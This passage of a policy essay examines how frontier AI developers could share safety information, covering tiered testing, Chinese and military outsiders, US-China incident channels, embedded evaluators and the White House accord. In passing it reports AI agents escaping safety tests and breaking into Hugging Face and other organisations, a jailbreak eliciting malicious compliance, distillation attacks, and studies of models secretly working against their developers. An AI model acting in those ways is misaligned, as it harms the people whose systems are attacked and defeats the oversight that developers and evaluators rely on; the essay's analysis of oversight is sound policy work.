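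Distillation makes the gap larger. California counts the compute used for the original training run and any later changes to the same model. But a company can train a new, smaller model on a frontier model's answers, and the compute behind the frontier model doesn't obviously count. The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation so that it could cover some of these models, but the Senate's amended definition of a frontier model mentions only compute.

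Revenue is a poor guide to danger too. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a very capable model and sell almost nothing. California would require it to provide a short report and notice of serious incidents, but no safety framework. An open-weight developer could be in the same position because it gives its model away. A subsidiary of a large company couldn't be, because California counts affiliated companies' revenue. New York first defined large developers by compute, but switched to the $500 million revenue test, which covers fewer companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

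California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But the department must keep them focused on models at the frontier, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if better models have come out.

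The Forum's definition has the same weakness, since the model it uses for comparison improves every year. A moving standard makes sense for choosing members who understand the newest systems, but a fixed level of danger would be better for deciding which models need testing.

### Testing by capability, charging by revenue

A tiered agreement could treat the danger of a model and the wealth of its developer as separate questions. It might work like this:

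1. **Any developer** can read public warnings and report accidents in confidence, without joining or paying.
2. **A developer that trains a model above a low compute threshold** gives it a short screening test, which the exchange pays for. It also receives confidential warnings about flaws in its own models.
3. **A developer whose model comes close to a capability of concern** has outsiders test it fully before release, regardless of the company's revenue and whether it plans to publish the weights.
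4. **The largest developers** also accept embedded evaluators, publish detailed safety frameworks and pay most of the bill.

A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a company that earns $50 billion, and $240,000 from one of Cohere's size. If a screening test cost $300,000, the large company's fee alone would pay for 100 tests and leave $20 million for fuller ones. These prices are guesses, but they suggest that a few large companies could pay for small companies' tests without much strain. The large companies would also benefit, because an accident at a start-up could lead to new regulation for all of them.

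One problem with the design is that a company can estimate its compute before training begins but learns what a model can do only afterwards. A start-up might therefore spend most of its money on a model and then discover that the model needs months of testing. A larger company could keep selling its existing models during such a delay. The exchange could promise small developers a quick answer, but it would need enough evaluators to keep that promise.

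A short screening test might also miss a dangerous ability that skilled users could bring out later. This matters most for open-weight models, since people can retrain them or connect them to better tools after release. If a model turns out to be dangerous a year later, the developer can warn people and stop distributing it, but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Testers would have to allow for future improvements when deciding what is safe to release, and nobody can say precisely how much to allow.

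## What if developers in China or secret state projects stay outside?

A law can require an American start-up to test a dangerous model, and larger American companies can invite the start-up to join their agreement. Neither measure has much effect on a Chinese company that stays outside the agreement, or on a military laboratory that never announces its models. How much this matters depends on what these developers disclose anyway and how far they are behind the leaders.

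### How closed are Chinese developers?

In some respects, Chinese developers are more open than American ones. Most of their leading models are open-weight, and several come with detailed technical reports. DeepSeek's report on V3 puts the full training at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices. OpenAI and Anthropic keep such figures secret. In the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, compared with 35 for OpenAI and 31 for Meta.

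Chinese companies disclose less about safety. Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted 12 company frameworks, none from mainland China.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do. Some of these commitments resemble the Seoul text, but the companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

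In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models against them. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons. Any American company can read and use these results, but the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

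The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies scored well below these three, with a D for Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and DeepSeek and a D− for Alibaba. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, also got a D. The grades may understate Chinese companies' safety work, because these companies have to submit security assessments to regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, and outsiders rarely see the assessments.

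Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. An American agency has an interest in that result, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on DeepSeek's model. Outsiders can't use such tests to learn whether DeepSeek has a stronger unreleased model, or whether one of its agents has ever escaped from a test.

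### Why it is hard for the two sides to talk

Chinese law makes it hard for companies to warn foreigners about some flaws. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require technology companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days. They also forbid people to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. If it does, a Chinese company that found one in Claude could tell Anthropic but not the other members of the Frontier Model Forum.

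The Chinese government takes prompt reporting of software flaws seriously. In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

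Export controls restrict what American companies can share with Zhipu, the only mainland Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments with them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. American companies now need a licence to send it controlled technology. The controls don't apply to published information, so posting a safety finding on a website is legally much easier than emailing it to Zhipu.

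Mistrust between the governments adds to these problems. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said they were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described American labs' lead as the best defence. That week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A Chinese company that is losing access to chips because of the US government has little reason to tell its American rivals how much computing power it has left.

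### Military and classified projects

Secret government projects are even harder to include, because they may publish nothing. A company can't make promises on behalf of an army, and laws on AI often leave armies out. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

However, many military projects start with a commercial model. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A transparency agreement could cover the original model, and any warning about that model would also help its military users. But if the armed forces retrain the model or connect it to weapons, the company may not be allowed to report what happens next, and an embedded evaluator would need a security clearance to find out.

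These projects are growing. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless clear rules set out which decisions humans must make.

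Governments also have a reason to keep hazards secret. The US National Security Agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and used it for spying. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals. An intelligence agency that discovered how to hijack a rival's AI agents would also be tempted to keep the method secret so it could use it.

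### Sharing information against outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about Chinese companies to stop them from copying American models. The three use the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Hindustan Times. An unnamed source said US officials have estimated that such distillation costs American companies billions of dollars a year in profit.

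Distilling a model takes millions of questions, which a company can spread over many accounts to avoid notice. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which is too few to make any one account look unusual. If one company recognises a network of such accounts and shares its payment details or the wording of its prompts, the others can search for the same network.

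The companies say that distillation is dangerous as well as costly to them, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse, such as helping someone make a pathogen. This concern is reasonable, but they would lose customers to a cheap copy even if its safeguards were perfect, so commercial interest alone is enough to explain the exchange. The exchange shows that rivals can share information quickly when doing so protects all of them from a common competitor. It is much weaker evidence that they would share something that would lose them customers.

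Sharing doesn't seem to have solved the problem either. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). After OpenAI and Anthropic made copying harder, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Google had been part of the exchange since at least April, so either the warnings weren't enough or Google acted on them less firmly than the other two. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks, and a company wouldn't see anything odd in its own accounts.

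Several prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). A hidden flaw in one of these models would carry over to the American products built on it, so American companies have a practical reason to want safety warnings from the Chinese developers they are trying to keep out.

### What the two governments have said and done

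When Amodei proposed pacing in September, neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed it. Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The accusation is overstated, but it has some basis, because Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. Chinese leaders have little reason to join a plan meant to keep China behind.

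The two governments were already discussing accidents, which turned out to be easier. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out export controls on chips. Five days later, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

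The announcements don't define an incident, set a deadline or name the office that would receive a warning. In an interview reported by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he wanted the talks to cover runaway agents and attackers who don't work for any state. In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked. His government wasn't offering to slow them down, but he didn't object to companies doing it themselves.

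Beijing sees talks with Washington as only part of a solution. Asked whether they were a sufficient framework for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The dialogue has since grown a little. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange ways of evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That would go beyond accident warnings and include some of what the Frontier Model Forum's members do. The two sides confirmed a second round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

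After Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. It isn't clear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

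None of this has made either side less competitive. Trump told reporters the day after the meeting that "whoever wins SI wins." He also said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggests the September agreement may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

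### How far behind are the outsiders?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, including Meta's, were only about three months behind the best models of any kind.

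Both estimates predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei thinks progress became drastically faster. If American companies are speeding up by using AI to build AI, the gap may have grown. Alberto considers China too far behind to threaten the American lead, while McGuire considers it close. Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but good models need fewer of the best chips as training methods improve.

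The gap between released models can also differ from the real one. Suppose American companies keep a new model to themselves for three months before releasing it, and Chinese companies wait one month. If Chinese releases trail American ones by seven months, the newest models in the laboratories are nine months apart. A Chinese company could also be several months behind overall but level in one dangerous field, such as hacking.

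Outsiders can't estimate how far behind a secret state project is. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide from satellites. But a government could order a company to hand over its finished model, or steal it, and then retrain it in secret, so its project would start level with the leading developers.

### Which benefits survive?

Companies can still benefit from sharing information when some developers stay outside, but some benefits depend on being ahead.

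| Benefit of sharing | Outsider is months behind | Outsider is level | Outsider is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about flaws | Survives | Survives, but members miss what the outsider knows | Survives for known flaws, but the outsider meets new ones first |
| Pooled evidence of rare failures | Survives | Survives for members' models | Members' tests may not reveal how the newest models fail |
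| Reassurance that rivals are careful | Mostly survives | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Evidence for governments | Survives | Survives, but officials fear losing the race if they act on it | More useful for planning defences than for setting limits |
| Time to prepare for a new danger | About as long as the gap | None | None |
| Checking a limit on pace | Useful while the lead lasts | Of little use, since members would probably abandon the limit | Of little use |

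The benefits of sharing warnings and pooling evidence depend least on outsiders joining, because they come from improving the members' own models. If six companies fix a flaw that lets agents escape, agents can no longer use it to escape from those companies, whatever happens in China. Members could learn more by testing Chinese open-weight models together and adding the results to the shared evidence, but they couldn't do this with a secret project's models.

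Members could do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals can choose which model to use. Suppose American companies stop their models from helping people to hack power stations. If a Chinese developer releases an equally capable open-weight model seven months later, hackers can use that instead. The companies' precautions would still be worthwhile if the electricity industry used those seven months to repair its systems, and an early, detailed warning from the companies would help it to do so. The industry would not have this extra time if the outside developer were as advanced as the American companies.

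Five American companies that can prove their caution to one another have little else to worry about while outside developers are far behind. Once a Chinese developer or a state project catches up, that proof is no longer enough to reassure them.

### How much delay can a lead buy?

A transparency agreement takes little time away from development, so its members lose little ground to outsiders by joining. A pacing agreement can let outsiders catch up. If members slow down while a developer seven months behind continues at full speed, the outsider draws level once the members have delayed themselves by seven months in total, whether they stop completely or slow down gradually.

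Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead doesn't cover even the shorter of these. But part of the outsider's progress may come from copying the members, and that part would slow down with them. If a fraction d of its progress depends on theirs in this way, the delay they can afford is:

delay = lead / (1 − d)

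If half of the outsider's progress depends on the members' discoveries (d = 0.5), a seven-month lead lets the members delay for 14 months. They can delay for a full year if d is at least 0.42. If the outsider makes all its own discoveries, d is zero and the members can delay for only seven months.

Nobody has measured d, and it would probably fall as the outsider caught up and had less to copy. But the formula shows a tension between two popular American arguments, that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation and that China would soon overtake American companies if they slowed down. The more Chinese companies owe to distillation, the longer they would take to pull ahead.

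### Does openness help outsiders catch up?

Critics of openness can point to cases in which an announcement alone was enough to help rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's full chain of thought and said little about the training, but the release showed that using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length worked extremely well. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

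The same case suggests that keeping methods secret has limited value. OpenAI withheld most of the details of how o1 worked and still lost most of its lead on reasoning within months. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, and OpenAI suspected it of distillation, which requires access to the product but not to published research. An American agreement to share jailbreaks would have added very little to what DeepSeek could learn from using o1.

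A transparency agreement would help developers outside it more if it covered the training plans Belfield lists. A Chinese company could learn which approach to try next from a published description of a model's training data or expected capability. Sharing the plans confidentially would reduce this risk, but it would give Chinese spies a single place to look for every leading company's plans.

The usual reply is that information about hazards helps everyone, including the company that shares it, because an accident in China can hurt Americans. This argument is convincing for accidents. If a training method makes agents hide what they are doing, American companies would want DeepSeek to know that before it tries the method. The warning would save DeepSeek the time of a failed experiment, but it would probably improve DeepSeek's safety more than its speed.

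The reply is weaker for misuse. A warning about a jailbreak helps DeepSeek protect its next model, but the Chinese government could also use it to get round an American model's safeguards until the developer fixes them. The reply fails completely for some of what the Frontier Model Forum calls threats. If Moonshot received the Forum's list of signs that an account belongs to a distillation campaign, it could avoid showing those signs.

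### What can distrustful rivals tell each other?

Some facts would be worth telling a rival even if relations were very poor.

| Information | Could the US and China exchange it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent is attacking systems in the other country | Yes, because both want to avoid retaliation | Proving that the attack was an accident |
| Ways to test whether people can keep control of a model | Yes | A test can hint at what the tester's own models can do |
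| A jailbreak of the other side's model | Sometimes, if it goes straight to the developer | Spies may prefer to keep it |
| Detailed results on weapons or hacking | Only as a general warning | The details reveal capabilities and could help attackers |
| How to detect distillation | No | The rival could use it to avoid detection |

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information of the first kind. In September 1971 they signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, and to give advance notice of missile launches towards each other's territory. The agreement didn't limit how many missiles either side could build. Their first limits on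 long-range missile launchers came eight months later, in a separate agreement.

The idea made sense because an accident could look like an attack, so a country whose missile had gone off by mistake would want its enemy to know it was an accident. AI agents create the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a safety test, but a Chinese hospital under attack from American agents might not guess that they came from a test. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

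An AI accident is harder to prove than a nuclear one, though. A government that had deliberately attacked its rival could blame a runaway agent. The best evidence against such a false claim would be the agent's records, but sharing them might reveal how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information.

Governments also have to learn of accidents before they can report them to each other. Triolo says that the United States and China would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. California already requires such reports and New York will from January 2027, but there is no general federal requirement. A warning about an American AI agent might therefore have to go from a company to a state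 office and then to the federal government before anyone could alert China.

Judging by the Soviet record, China and the United States may tell each other about AI agents that have already crossed the border, but not about an escape that the other side can't see. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Moscow said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish scientists had detected the radiation. When a missile tube exploded on a Soviet nuclear submarine near Bermuda that October, Moscow told Washington within about a day. The Americans were likely to notice a burning submarine near their coast, while the Soviet leadership may have hoped to keep an accident at home quiet.

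A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined.

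## Who would check the disclosures, and what would keep companies in?

A company that joins an agreement and sends every report can still withhold bad news. It can omit a failed test, delay a report until the model is on sale, or define an incident so narrowly that nothing counts. The 2026 break-ins included examples of the last two. Google's case stayed private for about seven weeks after the company learned of it, and Irregular described break-ins at several organisations as a single issue.

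If nobody checks, a company's claim that nothing went wrong is weak evidence. If, for example, 20 of 100 companies have had a serious incident and half of those keep quiet about it, 90 companies report nothing, and ten of them (11%) are hiding an incident. If an outside checker uncovers eight of the ten hidden incidents, 82 companies still have a clean record, and only two of them (2.4%) are hiding an incident. Checking also helps honest companies, because others have more reason to believe them.

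A checker can also see what a company left out of a published document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. The reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

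Anthropic has gone furthest in embedding outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a good enough reason.

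METR can publish what it finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This rule is sensible because readers who know that something is missing can take that into account.

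Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

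The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told Reuters it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. New evaluators probably do make mistakes, but the arrangement also means they have to stay on good terms with Anthropic until they earn the right to criticise it freely.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR has said that it refuses payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to Accenture, which reportedly receives $200 million a year from Anthropic. That is only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but it is probably a large sum for the part of Accenture that does the evaluating.

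Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic found its four known break-ins by searching about 481 million transcripts. Six people each reading 200 transcripts a day for 250 days would get through 300,000, or 0.06% of the total. If they chose transcripts at random, they would have about a 1 in 400 chance of coming across any of the four break-ins.

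Evaluators would search for suspicious behaviour, probably with the help of AI, rather than choose what to examine at random. METR and Redwood Research had to do this when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. One of the investigators later wrote that their AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A small team may therefore do more good by checking how Anthropic looks for incidents than by looking for them itself.

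Embedded evaluators don't automatically help rivals warn each other. Other METR staff can't see the work of METR's team at Anthropic, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also stops METR from privately warning OpenAI, which it is also due to assess. OpenAI has to wait until METR publishes or Anthropic sends the warning itself. The companies could make an exception for urgent hazards, which would make METR a trusted intermediary as well as an evaluator.

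### OpenAI's narrower version

On the day Anthropic made its commitment in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms come mainly from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and publish two reports.
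- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

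OpenAI is giving assessors some valuable material, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

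If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, so an employee with something embarrassing to report might well keep quiet. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

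The largest gap is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as thezvi points out. That was one of the main jobs Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and its agreement with Apollo doesn't allow it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. The programme is still worth having, though it isn't what Altman promised.

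Goodfire's independence is also questionable. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the offer, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. An assessor might hesitate to offend a company that could buy it, or an investor that competes with the company being assessed might have an interest in the findings.

A company can influence an outside report without having a veto, because even an assessor with no financial ties needs the company to invite it back. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions except confidential information. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions about the report reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after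 serious incidents. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

### What the White House accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, calls for each company to set up four layers of oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, these are internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

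The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced dates after its AI task force met the companies, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

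None of the four layers requires a company to share anything with rivals or the public. The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but they could do that without telling each other about any incidents. An auditor could discover a dangerous flaw and the board could deal with it without the company having to tell anyone outside.

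The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company hires its own auditor, a month before the deadline for having the minimum standards that the auditor will check. Because each company sets its own standards, one with lax standards could pass its audit while one with strict standards failed. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

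The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI described its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, although Altman had already promised more than those commitments cover. The accord also has signatories that other arrangements lack, such as Nvidia and xAI, which don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

### Meta and the planned standards body

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the accord despite rejecting industry-wide coordination. The accord is consistent with his position because it starts from the same premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Meta seems willing to hire an auditor to check it, but not to follow standards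 written by its competitors.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write common standards through a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 gives the fullest account of its planned work:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
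- certifying independent auditors.

The third and fourth could be especially useful. Researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments found that vague promises are hard to check. The accord's signatories need auditors soon.

The planners haven't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think has too few resources. They have discussed well-known people to run SAFA, including the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached all of them by late September. One possible scientific adviser is Beth Barnes, the chief executive of METR. If she took the role, SAFA would have to keep her out of any decision about certifying METR.

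FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator the planners are using as their model, gets much of its power from the law. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join, so a firm can't simply carry on after FINRA expels it. FINRA can inspect and fine firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Even with these powers, FINRA's examiners inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud. SAFA would start with voluntary membership and no government supervision, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

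The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stan writes that the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

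As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch, which they had hoped for by early 2027.

The voluntary checks differ most in who hears about a problem:

| Check | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who receives the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Terms unclear, but METR's policy has been to refuse payment | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff see | Anthropic and the public, with limited cuts | METR can publish, but there is no set penalty |
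| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI, and the public in part | Some assessors can publish, but there is no set penalty |
| Auditors under the accord | The company, which hires them | Whatever the company and auditor agree | The company's board committee | The committee should see that the company fixes it |
| SAFA | Unclear | Undecided | Undecided | No powers announced |

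### What would make it costly to cheat or leave?

Since none of these checks has a set penalty, companies would need other reasons to stay honest.

A company can withdraw a public promise whenever it likes, but a contract can make withdrawing expensive. For example, a company could agree to pay an evaluator a large sum if it ended the evaluator's access early. It could also promise six months' notice before leaving an exchange, so that rivals would know something had changed before the company stopped sending warnings.

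Businesses that buy cloud services often ask for an auditor's report on the supplier's security. They could ask for a similar report on an AI model, and a company that left the scheme might then lose sales. This would work best for dangers that affect the customers themselves.

In his November essay, Amodei describes asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's success. thezvi worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what applicants value.

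An AI insurer could charge less to a company that let evaluators in, much as a mutual insurer raises premiums for badly run nuclear plants. The model is attractive, but insurers need a record of past accidents to set a price, and several large American ones asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Premiums also give no incentive to a company that pays for its own losses instead of buying insurance.

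OpenAI and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, which would make a false claim about safety audits riskier. Listed American companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors about something important. They also have to disclose cyberattacks on their own systems within four business days of deciding that the attacks matter to investors, but that rule wouldn't clearly cover an attack by a company's agents on somebody else.

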